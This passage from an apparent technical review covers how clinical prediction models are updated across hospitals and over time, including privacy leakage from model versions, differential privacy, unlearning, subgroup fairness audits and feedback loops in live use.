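*Review learning* (2022) introduces RevL, a method that sends no patient-level data between hospitals. The receiving hospital uses the old model to make its own replay examples. It starts with random numbers in place of a patient's features and adjusts them until the old model's output for, say, "will develop heart disease" is as strong as it was, on average, for real patients. It generates 512 examples this way in every pass through the data. The updated model then trains on the hospital's real patients and also learns to match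 the old model's predictions on the artificial ones. These two parts of the loss are weighted in proportion to the numbers of new and old patients.

Unlike ordinary generative replay, RevL needs no separate generator. The artificial patients don't have to be realistic. For example, a yes-or-no feature such as a diagnosis can have a value of 0.4.

The Korean RevL study first divided two datasets into three, four or five simulated hospitals each, choosing splits that made the hospitals as different as possible. One dataset covers deaths from sepsis in MIMIC-III, and the other covers cardiovascular disease in people with diabetes. After training the model at each hospital, the study tested it on patients from all of them. The table gives the lowest AUROC from these tests.

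| Data and number of hospitals | Smallest first: fine-tuning | Smallest first: RevL | Largest first: fine-tuning | Largest first: RevL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 3 | 0.612 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.626 |
| Sepsis, 4 | 0.528 | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.675 |
| Sepsis, 5 | 0.578 | 0.656 | 0.543 | 0.675 |
| Diabetes, 3 | 0.640 | 0.706 | 0.625 | 0.713 |
| Diabetes, 4 | 0.648 | 0.717 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| Diabetes, 5 | 0.667 | 0.711 | 0.570 | 0.570 |

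RevL was ahead of fine-tuning in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 0.013 to 0.132. The other two were exact ties, probably from the first hospital, where both methods start with the same model and there is nothing to forget yet. RevL's highest score during the sequence differed little from fine-tuning's, ranging from 0.013 below to 0.029 above it. Training on pooled records gave the best score in all six settings.

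The team then took the model to three real Korean hospitals with 106,508 diabetes patients in total. Security rules prevented the hospitals from installing automated software, so the researchers went to each one in person and, at one of them, trained on a laptop. When they trained in order from the largest hospital to the smallest, the final model had an AUROC of 0.710 with RevL and 0.655 with fine-tuning. On patients from the first hospital, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.263 with RevL and 0.094 with fine-tuning.

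In the opposite order, RevL improved the AUROC only slightly. The largest hospital supplied 39% of the patients and came last in that order, so a model that mainly fitted the last hospital could still do fairly well overall. The reported p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. With three training runs per method, it is the lowest value a one-sided version of the test can give. It accounts for variation between runs but not for which patients happened to be sampled. The team didn't compare RevL with EWC or any other protective method.

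RevL's artificial patients add no privacy risk beyond that of the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights could generate them. They usually show what is typical of a group rather than reproducing one person. However, *Review learning* assumes the weights are not sensitive and leaves protection against privacy attacks to future work.

### What weights and successive versions reveal

Models tend to fit the patients they trained on better than other patients. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's data uses this difference to infer whether that person was in the training set. If the training set contained only COVID-19 patients, learning that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) measures the risk by how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly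 flagging very few non-members. The paper links this measure to the GDPR's test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single out a person. Keeping raw records on site therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is anonymous.

Updating adds to the risk because an observer can compare versions. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, show why with the simplest possible model, a running average. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of all its patients so far and adds 100 patients a month. The average is 60 after eleven months and 60.5 after twelve. The average age of the twelfth month's patients must then be

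$$12 \times 60.5 - 11 \times 60 = 66$$

Someone who sees only the final figure has to look for one patient among 1,200, but seeing the last two figures narrows the search to 100. Michel and colleagues prove that, for such averages, the risk depends on the size of the batch and on how unusual the patient is, so earlier batches offer no protection. Small weekly updates, which suit an outbreak, therefore expose each patient more than large quarterly ones.

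Trained models leak in a similar way. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, trained a language model on Reddit comments and then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. By comparing the two versions, they recovered a phrase that occurred only six times in the new messages. Neither full retraining nor mixing in extra harmless text prevented such leaks. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that access to both versions of a model also reveals more than access to one when the update only corrects existing records.

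An observer may even learn when someone's data entered or left the training set. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Timing is Everything* by tracking a model's confidence about one record through 60 or 80 updates. They give the example of a service that learns from users' recent questions. If a user asks about symptoms while ill and later requests deletion, the dates would indicate roughly when the user was ill. In a hospital model, the date of entry would indicate roughly when the patient was admitted. Showing only the predicted label instead of the probabilities reduced the leak, but doctors need the probability from a clinical risk model.

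These experiments mostly used text, images, or census and loan records, so they don't show that a clinical risk model with a few dozen features leaks as much. Most outsiders also can't query a hospital's model at will. But hospitals that train in sequence give each other the model itself, which is far more than query access. If the second hospital gets the model back after the third has updated it, the second can compare it with the version it sent, and the whole difference comes from the third hospital's patients.

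### Differential privacy, and what replay does to it

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a training procedure releases. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. A procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The privacy loss $\varepsilon$ limits how much one patient's record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so a result with a probability of 1% without a patient's record has a probability of at most about 2.7% with it. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise reduces accuracy, and the reduction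 may differ between groups of patients.

Suppose a hospital makes twelve monthly updates, each with a privacy loss of 1 and each on different patients. A patient from January affects later versions of the model through January's weights, but further computation on an already private result doesn't increase the privacy loss. Tobaben and colleagues prove that each patient's loss stays at 1, however many updates follow.

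Suppose the hospital keeps that patient's record in a replay store and uses it in all twelve updates. Basic composition, the simplest accounting rule, adds the losses and gives an upper bound of 12. Since $e^{12}$ is about 163,000, the guarantee offers little protection. More exact accounting can give a lower total, but the loss still grows each time the hospital uses the record. The loss also accumulates without replay if a patient comes back and appears in several monthly batches.

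The hospital can avoid this by incurring the privacy loss for old data only once. In January, it could train a private generator of artificial patients with a privacy loss of 1, in addition to the loss of 1 for the model. It could then replay the artificial patients every month, and the January patients' total would stay at 2. Private importance values for EWC would work the same way. Both losses count, as *Canonicalized Stable-List Replay for Private Federated Continual Learning over Language-Model Embeddings* (2026) points out for a method that replays private summaries of text. Its privacy figures cover only the summaries, so a working system would have to add the privacy loss from training.

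A replay store that never leaves the hospital adds to the privacy loss only when the hospital uses it in an update. Tobaben and colleagues still advise against keeping one, because it may leak or break storage rules. Their own methods keep only private results between updates. On two image benchmarks, these methods were more accurate than an earlier private method with a memory, at privacy losses of 1 and 8.

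They also found that noise in the weights can't hide a patient's presence in the data if the program adds a diagnosis to its list of possible answers because that one patient has it. A private rule for adding diagnoses prevents this leak but leaves out rare ones. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, it leaves out a diagnosis with fewer than 13 cases at least 99% of the time. This could exclude a new disease early in an outbreak. The problem doesn't arise if the model's possible outcomes stay the same.

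### Training in sequence or at the same time

Federated learning is the main alternative to passing a model from hospital to hospital. A central server sends the same model to every hospital, each trains it on its own patients, and the server averages the returned weights. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ patients and returns weights $w_k$, the new model is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}\,w_k$$

The hospitals repeat this for many rounds. No hospital trains last, so the model doesn't drift towards the most recent one. But the hospitals have to take part at the same time and stay connected to the server, which the Korean hospitals' security rules did not allow. Sequential training needs only one transfer per hospital, and new hospitals can join later. Amrollahi and colleagues add that an averaged model may not suit any single hospital well.

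A model averaged across hospitals can still forget last month's patients if every hospital trains only on this month's. In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) combined federated learning with EWC, differential privacy and a form of replay. Each site stores up to 20 prototypes per finding instead of X-rays. A prototype is a typical internal representation, stored with the model's outputs for it. The team split one hospital's chest X-rays into four simulated sites and three periods, with six findings labelled in the first period, eight in the second and ten in the third. They measured forgetting as the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on earlier periods.

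| Training | AUROC | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, all periods together | 86.8% | 1.2 |
| Federated fine-tuning, period by period | 80.4% | 9.7 |
| Each site alone, with EWC and prototypes | 83.1% | 4.9 |
| Federated, with EWC and prototypes | 86.2% | 2.0 |
| The same with moderate privacy noise | 85.9% | 2.2 |
| The same with strong privacy noise | 84.6% | 3.0 |

EWC and prototypes recovered most of the performance that fine-tuning lost, and moderate noise lowered performance by only 0.3 points. Real hospitals differ from one another more than four parts of one hospital's archive do, so forgetting and the drawbacks of preventing it could both be greater in practice.

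The privacy guarantee is harder to judge than the accuracy. Sinhal and colleagues give $\varepsilon$ only as a single-digit number, so the factor $e^\varepsilon$ could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8,100. The guarantee also applies to each X-ray rather than each patient, and the archive has an average of 3.4 X-rays per patient. By basic composition, someone with four X-rays could have four times the stated privacy loss. Prototypes from old X-rays also influence every later training step at their site, and the paper doesn't describe how its privacy accounting covers this reuse. Sinhal and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes may still leak information.

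### Why deleting a record does not undo its influence

Suppose a patient whose record was used in a January update asks the hospital in December to erase their data. The hospital can delete the record from its database and replay store, but the January update has already changed the model's weights, and every later update built on them. The patient's data may also have influenced EWC's importance values, the old predictions that later versions learned to match, or a generator. If the model has been passed to other hospitals, they have copies of all this.

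Some simple models allow exact removal. If a hospital keeps the sum and count of its patients' ages, it can subtract one patient and get the same average as if that person had never been included. This doesn't work for a neural network, because each training step depended on weights that earlier patients had helped to set. The sure way to remove a patient is to go back to the version before January's update and repeat all twelve updates without that patient. This requires the other patients' records from every month, so a hospital that deleted them to comply with storage limits can no longer do it.

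Even perfect retraining can harm privacy. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that someone who compares the versions from before and after a deletion can learn about the deleted data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that people who never asked for deletion can be exposed too. Suppose a hospital publishes the median age of five patients aged 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which is 60. If the 80-year-old withdraws and the hospital publishes a new median, using the lower of the two middle values, it reveals another patient's exact age, 50. Cohen and colleagues also construct a task in which someone who controls a small number of records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time. That task is artificial, and no one has shown the same for a clinical model. Applying differential privacy across all the published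 versions would prevent such reconstruction, but it might make the model much less accurate.

Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence on a model without full retraining. In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) tested four unlearning methods on two language models that assign ten common diagnoses to hospital notes from MIMIC-III. The table shows results for one of the models after a request to remove 128 of its 30,257 training notes.

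| Model | F1 on new notes | F1 on the removed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Retrained without the notes | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with training on kept notes | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial unlearning with protected weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the unwanted notes, ruined the model unless combined with training on the notes to be kept. Sharma and colleagues judge that SCRUB, which alternates between making the model forget some notes and preserving its behaviour on the rest, gives the best balance. But SCRUB slightly raised the model's score on the removed notes, whereas retraining lowered it. When the team removed up to 5% of the training notes, SCRUB was the only method that kept the second model's performance close to that of a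 retrained model.

The benchmark's privacy test can't show whether any method worked. It measures how well an attacker can tell removed notes from notes the model never saw, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1. The model scored 0.04 before any removal, equivalent to 52% accuracy. In a similar test with 64 notes, it scored 0.03 before removal and 0.07 after retraining without those notes, even though retraining removes their influence completely. Either this model leaks little about its training notes, or the attack is too weak to detect the leak.

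*AMNESIA* (2026) is a similar benchmark for models that answer medical questions. It contains 70,560 questions about 8,820 patient notes and tests requests to forget either individual patients or everyone with a given disease. Hospitals that update a model in turn would face the harder case of a series of deletion requests arriving between updates, but Sharma and colleagues leave repeated deletion to future work. All the methods in their benchmark also start with a list of the notes to remove and the notes to keep, so a hospital that has received only the model's weights could not use them as tested.

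## Subgroup audits: who gains and who loses from an update

Most of the results so far are averages over all the patients in a period or at a hospital, and average performance can improve while the model gets worse for some patients. A subgroup audit checks for this by measuring performance separately for each group, such as women and men, before and after an update. Such audits are uncommon. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported any measure of fairness.

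### Measures that can disagree

An audit can compare a model's sensitivity, specificity, calibration or AUROC across patient groups. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, so the model misses a larger share of cases in a group with lower sensitivity. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. Calibration is worse in a group when predicted risks are further from observed risks, as measured, for example, by a higher integrated calibration index (ICI). A lower AUROC in a group means that the model ranks patients within that group less well.

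These measures can conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 40%, and both figures are exactly right in both groups. The hospital flags everyone above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 40% risk | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with a 5% risk | 500 | 900 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 225 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.47 |
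| Specificity | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The calibration gap is zero, but the model misses more than half of the cases in group B because most of them occur in patients whose risk really was low. To equalize sensitivity between the groups, the hospital would have to treat patients with the same risk differently depending on their group. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the choice of measure a policy decision, since the right trade-off for critical care may be wrong for screening.

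### How an average hides a loss

Suppose 95% of the patients with the outcome are in group A and 5% are in group B. An update changes the number of cases the model finds as follows.

| | Cases | Found before | Found after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950 | 760 | 798 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Group B | 50 | 39 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 799 | 828 | 0.799 | 0.828 |

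This update passes a check on overall sensitivity, which would fall only if the new model missed all 50 cases in group B. The average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted equally, reveals the problem because it drops from 0.79 to 0.72.

Even a separate check on group B needs a lot of data. With 50 cases, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 0.60 is about ±0.14. The first-wave test set in Oxford had about 28 deteriorations, so a group with 5% of the cases would have contributed one or two of them.

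### How updating produces gaps

Groups that a virus reaches late, or that are small to begin with, have little influence on a model's first updates. In *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used emergency records from four English hospital trusts. In Oxford, Black patients made up 1.2% of the pre-pandemic patients but 3.4% of those with COVID-19 in the first wave. The share of South Asian patients rose from 2.3% to 4.4%. Even so, the first wave supplied only 29 Black and 38 South Asian patients with the disease. The team then tested the resulting model in Birmingham, on records that included 13,883 South Asian patients.

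A small replay store has the same weakness. If a hospital keeps 256 old records at random and group B makes up 5% of its patients, about 13 of those records will come from group B. At a death rate of 10%, only about one of those 13 patients would have died.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also gives small groups little protection, because it averages a weight's importance over all old patients. In the earlier example with one weight, the old patients' curvature was 4 and the updated weight was 1.4. If only 5% of the old patients depend on that weight, the curvature falls to 0.2 and the updated weight is 2.67. The average harm to the patients who depend on it is then 17 times as large as in the earlier example.

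*Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) describes another way an update can harm a group, which occurs when new data resemble old data from a different group. Suppose young women with COVID-19 have readings like those of older men with heart failure, but a lower risk. Training on the women's data would then lower the predicted risk for the men.

Labels can also be less complete in one group. Suppose 20% of group B have the disease, but doctors test so few of them that they find only half the cases. The records show a rate of 10%, and an update fitted to those records halves the predicted risk. The updated model then appears perfectly calibrated in an audit that uses the same labels. The breathing model has a similar problem because pulse oximeters tend to read too high in people with dark skin. Staff may therefore give these patients oxygen later, and the record shows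 no deterioration at the time it began.

*BiasPruner* (2024), which proposes a method for medical images, warns that bias can also carry over from one update to the next and grow. The choice of update method seems to matter. In *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognize new findings on chest X-rays in five steps. The best performers were Learning without forgetting and a variant called Pseudo-Label, which first turns the old model's predictions into yes-or-no labels. Pseudo-Label had the smaller gaps between groups, a difference that average performance did not show.

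### Ten years of surgery

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) report the fullest study of it in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using data on 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained random forests on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with and without updates. Whenever overall calibration worsened, a program chose among several forms of recalibration and applied the same correction to all patients. It updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

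Before any drift, sensitivity was already 0.14 lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 0.18 lower in the pneumonia model, while specificity was 0.11 and 0.09 higher. The team found no clear difference in AUROC or calibration. Women had fewer of these outcomes and the threshold was the same for everyone, so the gaps in sensitivity and specificity largely follow the pattern in the example with two risk levels. However, the test data included few operations on women, so the AUROC gap between women and men in the mortality model could have been anywhere from −0.22 to 0.12.

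The gaps then changed as follows.

| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Mortality | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Widened, though both groups did better |
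| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable |

The last row shows why the gap in calibration between men and women is a poor target by itself. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and held steady for women, so the gap narrowed. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, who made up only 9% of the cases, and in later years this left a larger gap than in the model without updates. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred not to update the model, although that improved calibration for neither group.

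Updating also lowered the readmission model's overall sensitivity below its starting level. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations, but the team kept the threshold at 8.8%. Recalibration probably lowered some patients' predicted risk below that threshold. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore needs to review its threshold and check which groups cross it.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Their comparison by race included only Black and White patients because other groups were too small to follow each quarter. The updates never changed the models' internal rules, so the study cannot show how refitting or fine-tuning would affect the same groups.

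### Audits of the pandemic models

For the New York survival calculator, Levy and colleagues report only small differences in performance by sex, race and ethnicity after logistic recalibration, and do not expect them to change the model's net benefit. This may be partly because the groups had similar death rates, so a single correction could suit them all. The 28-day death rates, calculated from the patient counts, were 12.6% for women and 15.4% for men, and 13.5% for Black patients, 14.9% for Asian patients and 15.0% for White patients.

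This is the best evidence that simple recalibration can work across groups in a pandemic. But it pools predictions from two years, so an overestimate for a group in one wave can cancel an underestimate in another. The audit also covers only the recalibrated model, so it shows how well the model performed for each group after the updates, but not which groups gained most from them.

Subasri and colleagues in Toronto measured how shifts in the data affected different groups of patients. When they moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients the AUROC rose by 0.07, although a measure that gives more weight to correct alarms fell by 0.26. A change in how often one hospital ordered BNP blood tests lowered the AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease.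 An audit that grouped patients only by ethnicity and sex could miss these losses by diagnosis.

The main results give no breakdown by group after the updates, so it isn't clear whether the updates repaired this damage. The trigger could also miss some of it, because a detector that compares 1,000 recent stays with earlier ones may not react to a large change in a group that supplies only 30 of those recent stays.

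Armstrong and Clifton made age and ethnicity their domains, but their final score is an average over the groups. A good score on five ethnic groups could therefore come from five similar results or from four very good ones and a poor one. They also left out groups in which no patient had died, because one can't calculate sensitivity without cases. These were some of the smallest ethnic groups, for which a model is hardest to check.

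### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

A hospital with few patients from a group could add records from elsewhere and retrain. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this with 12 US hospitals from the eICU database. For each hospital, they trained models to predict death using 1,500 stays, then added data from other hospitals. To find the most similar hospitals, they measured how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart.

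At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 0.583 to 0.833 and shrank the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.329 to 0.050. At another, the same strategy raised the overall AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855 but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. The second result resembles the example with groups A and B, but it is weak evidence because the group was probably very small. About 96% of that hospital's patients were White, so a test set of 400 would contain around seven Black patients, and a fall of 0.25 would mean wrong predictions for about two more of them. Shen and colleagues also suspect that small samples explain the drop.

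Other experiments suggest that the risk is real, even if that case is uncertain. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy in the worst-off group in 43% of cases. It attributes such harm to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the combined data but are useless for treating a patient. For example, if one hospital has sicker patients, a model can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the illness.

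Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, then asked whether a hospital could choose its additional data better. Adding a higher share or a larger number of patients from the target group did not reliably improve accuracy in that group. Similarity between hospitals didn't predict the result either. The best predictor was whether the new data brought the share of a group's patients that the model flagged closer to the share who had the outcome. This is partly arithmetic, because if 10% of a group have the outcome and the model flags 30%, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong.

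This suggests that a group's outcome rate deserves as much attention as its share of the training data. It also gives a hospital a quick check before an update, using only the number of flagged patients and outcomes in each group.

### Where privacy and fairness collide

Differential privacy adds the same amount of random noise to training regardless of group size. Suppose 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B contribute to a training step, and the program caps each patient's contribution to a weight's gradient at 1. If every patient in a group contributes the full 1 in the same direction, A's total is 950 and B's is 50. Noise with a typical size of 25 is about 3% of A's total but half of B's. The cap can add to the imbalance because it shrinks the largest gradients most, and these tend to come from patients the model fits badly. Noise that hardly affects overall accuracy can therefore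 erase most of what the model would have learned about a small group.

Deleting patients' data can also widen gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues removed random sets of records from trained networks and measured the standard deviation of sensitivity across ethnic groups. For the COVID-19 model in Oxford's second wave, it was 0.060 before removal. After 10% of the training records were removed, five existing unlearning methods gave values between 0.063 and 0.076. Retraining without those records gave 0.054, so in this case the increase came from the unlearning methods rather than the loss of data.

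The team's method gave 0.046. It resembles gradient episodic memory because it projects each forgetting step so that the step does not conflict with accuracy on the remaining patients or with fairness between groups. Its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.875 after retraining and at most 0.840 with existing methods.

Some comparisons at other hospitals include very few people. The Portsmouth data include 53 patients of mixed ethnicity and 15 Chinese patients. If 11% of them had COVID-19, as in the hospital as a whole, the sensitivities are based on about six cases in the first group and two in the second. The reported uncertainty reflects variation between repeated training runs and leaves out the sampling error from having so few cases. Real deletion requests also won't be random. If one group trusts the hospital less and withdraws more records, the model loses more of what it learned about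 that group.

A subgroup audit needs data that privacy rules restrict. Davis and colleagues kept race out of their models but had to link it to every prediction to measure the gaps between racial groups. In the English data, ethnicity was unknown for 12.8% of Oxford's pre-pandemic patients and 18.9% of its first-wave COVID-19 patients, so the audit could assign a smaller share of patients to an ethnic group when it was most needed. Chen and colleagues also had to merge Chinese patients into "Other" at two sites to avoid identifying anyone, so the model can't be audited separately for Chinese patients at those sites.

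### Balancing the replay store

A hospital can reserve an equal part of its replay store for each group. In a store of 256 records, this raises the number of group B patients from 13 to 128, and the number of deaths among them from about one to 13. Each update then includes enough of these patients to reveal when the model's predictions for them get worse.

Group B also loses more privacy. If the hospital stores the records of 5,000 earlier patients, 250 of them from group B, it keeps 51% of group B's records and 2.7% of group A's. A patient from group B is then 19 times as likely to have a record that is stored and used repeatedly.

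The clinical evidence is indirect. Tan and colleagues' results show that increasing a group's share of the data isn't enough by itself, but their additional patients came from other hospitals. Storing the hospital's own records avoids differences between hospitals, so balancing the groups may work better there. How the program picks records within a group also matters. In a test on coloured digits in *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022), two rules for choosing examples did slightly worse than random sampling, probably because they selected digits by colour instead of shape. A rule that stores "typical" patients could similarly fill a group's places with its most common kind of patient, so random sampling within each group is the safer default.

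### Recalibrating each group separately

Group-wise recalibration gives each group its own intercept, and perhaps its own slope. Like any recalibration, it can close a calibration gap but not an AUROC gap.

The main argument for subgroup audits is that corrections shared across groups have failed. Tan and colleagues recalibrated their models with one flexible curve, fitted to 200 patients pooled from all groups. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a hospital added data from the least helpful source.

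| | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recalibration | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| With shared recalibration | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

The paper says that recalibration improved the worst cases on average, but these figures show an improvement only for White patients. They were the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals, so the recalibration curve probably fitted them and moved other patients' predictions in the wrong direction. Fitting a separate curve for each group would avoid this if each group had enough data.

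Subgroups often have too few outcomes to support their own intercept. In New York, a window of 2,000 patients would contain about 160 Asian patients, of whom about 18 would have died. An intercept fitted to them would have a margin of error of about ±0.5 on the log-odds scale, so a true risk of 11% could be estimated as anywhere between 7% and 17%. With so few outcomes, a separate intercept can do more harm than the gap it is meant to correct. A compromise is to start each group at the shared intercept and let its value move away as its outcomes accumulate, as in Bayesian updating.

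Group-wise recalibration also makes the group a predictor. Two patients with identical readings would get different risks because of their recorded ethnicity, and the hospital would need a rule for patients whose ethnicity is unknown. Few people would object to separate intercepts by age band or hospital. For race, a hospital should first check whether the calibration gap comes from missing tests or faulty measurements, since recalibrating to the resulting labels would build the error into the model.

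### Limiting each group's loss

A hospital can also forbid an update to make any group much worse off. If $L_g$ is the average loss on stored or recent patients from group $g$, the program looks for new weights that satisfy

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_g(\theta)\le L_g(\theta_{\text{old}})+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every group } g$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much harm to a group the hospital will accept. This approach resembles gradient episodic memory, with patient groups in place of earlier domains. Chen and colleagues' results support the idea, although they used their projection to delete records rather than to learn from new ones.

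Fairness methods are often criticized for levelling down. Ceccon and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which methods made groups more equal by worsening the results for all of them. A limit on losses is less open to this objection because it doesn't require equality. Group A can gain as much as the data allow, provided that group B doesn't lose as a result. But the limit also preserves any gap that existed before the update, and it can block a necessary change if a group's stored patient data predate a new disease or treatment.

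The main practical weakness of a subgroup audit is that chance can make a harmless update look harmful in a small group. Suppose a harmless update changes the model's answer for ten of a group's 50 cases, and each change is as likely to be an improvement as a mistake. Sensitivity in the group will appear to fall by at least 0.08 about one time in six. With five such groups, at least one will show a fall of that size in about 60% of harmless updates. A hospital that sets a tight limit on falls in sensitivity for small groups would therefore reject many good updates, but a limit loose enough to avoid this would miss moderate harm. Pooling a group's cases over several months makes the check more reliable, but during an outbreak the older cases may no longer represent the patients now arriving.

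## Updating in live use: feedback, release checks and regulation

Few hospitals have had to check a live model that updates itself. Jenkins and colleagues reported in 2021 that healthcare rarely uses continually updated models, partly because hospitals lack suitable data and software, and because researchers have few methods for validating a model that keeps changing. In 2022, Feng and colleagues described most real updates as one-off and ad hoc. QRISK's developers do update it regularly, but on a fixed annual schedule. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine still has no systematic science of retraining. In two well-documented live systems, in Scotland and Toronto, people also decide whether to update the model.

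### Scotland's admission score

SPARRA estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland recalculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to plan extra care. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) report that version 3 ran unchanged from 2013 to 2023. For version 4, they replaced the regressions with a combination of tree-based models trained on the records of about 4.8 million residents.

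On held-out records, version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3, and better calibration. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more in version 4's group went on to have an emergency admission or die. The team also trained a model on early data and found no significant loss of performance up to 2017. Privacy rules kept the trained model inside a secure research environment, so it had to be trained again elsewhere before release. The team then compared the new copy's AUROC and calibration with the original's.

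Doctors could see version 3's scores while the training data for version 4 accumulated. If a high score led a doctor to prevent an admission, training on that outcome lowered version 4's risk estimates for similar patients. The same prevented admission counted as an error for version 3, so version 4 could have outperformed version 3 partly because doctors had prevented admissions by acting on version 3's scores.

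Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly worsens AUROC and calibration. This protects patients when version 4 underestimates their risk, but it would work badly in an outbreak. In the New York example, it would have kept showing a 20% risk of death for a patient after the correct figure had fallen to about 9%.

### How a prevented death becomes a low risk

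Suppose 1,000 inpatients have low oxygen saturation and a 30% risk of death under usual care. The model flags them all, doctors treat them more intensively, and the treatment prevents 40% of the deaths. As a result, 180 patients die instead of 300, and the recorded risk is 18%. If the hospital updates the model on these patients alone and flags everyone above 20%, the model will no longer flag similar patients.

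| Period | Predicted risk | Extra treatment | Deaths per 1,000 | Risk learned at the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 180 | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | No | 300 | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 180 | 18% |

The second period has 120 avoidable deaths because the first update learned from the model's own success.

Protecting the model against forgetting only delays this mistake. If the hospital retrains on all its records, including 1,000 similar patients from before the model's release, the predicted risk falls to 24% after one period and below 20% after six.

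Feedback can also cause a model's risk estimate to settle at a misleading value. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A model could settle on 30%, because that score would prompt milder treatment, which would leave the person with an actual risk of 30%.

An automatic trigger for updates can make matters worse. In the first period, the model predicts 30% and the hospital observes 18%, a gap of 0.12. If these patients make up more than a quarter of the ward, that gap alone raises the integrated calibration index above 0.03, the level at which Levy's team updated its models. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

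The records would look the same if a new drug had lowered everyone's risk to 18%, whether or not the model flagged them, and in that case the update would be correct. Simulated deployment on past records can't show how doctors would have responded to the updated predictions, because no doctor saw them.

### Repeated retraining in simulation

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this feedback with data on 130,000 intensive-care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. For the main test, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, trained a model to predict death, and retrained it after each period of simulated use.

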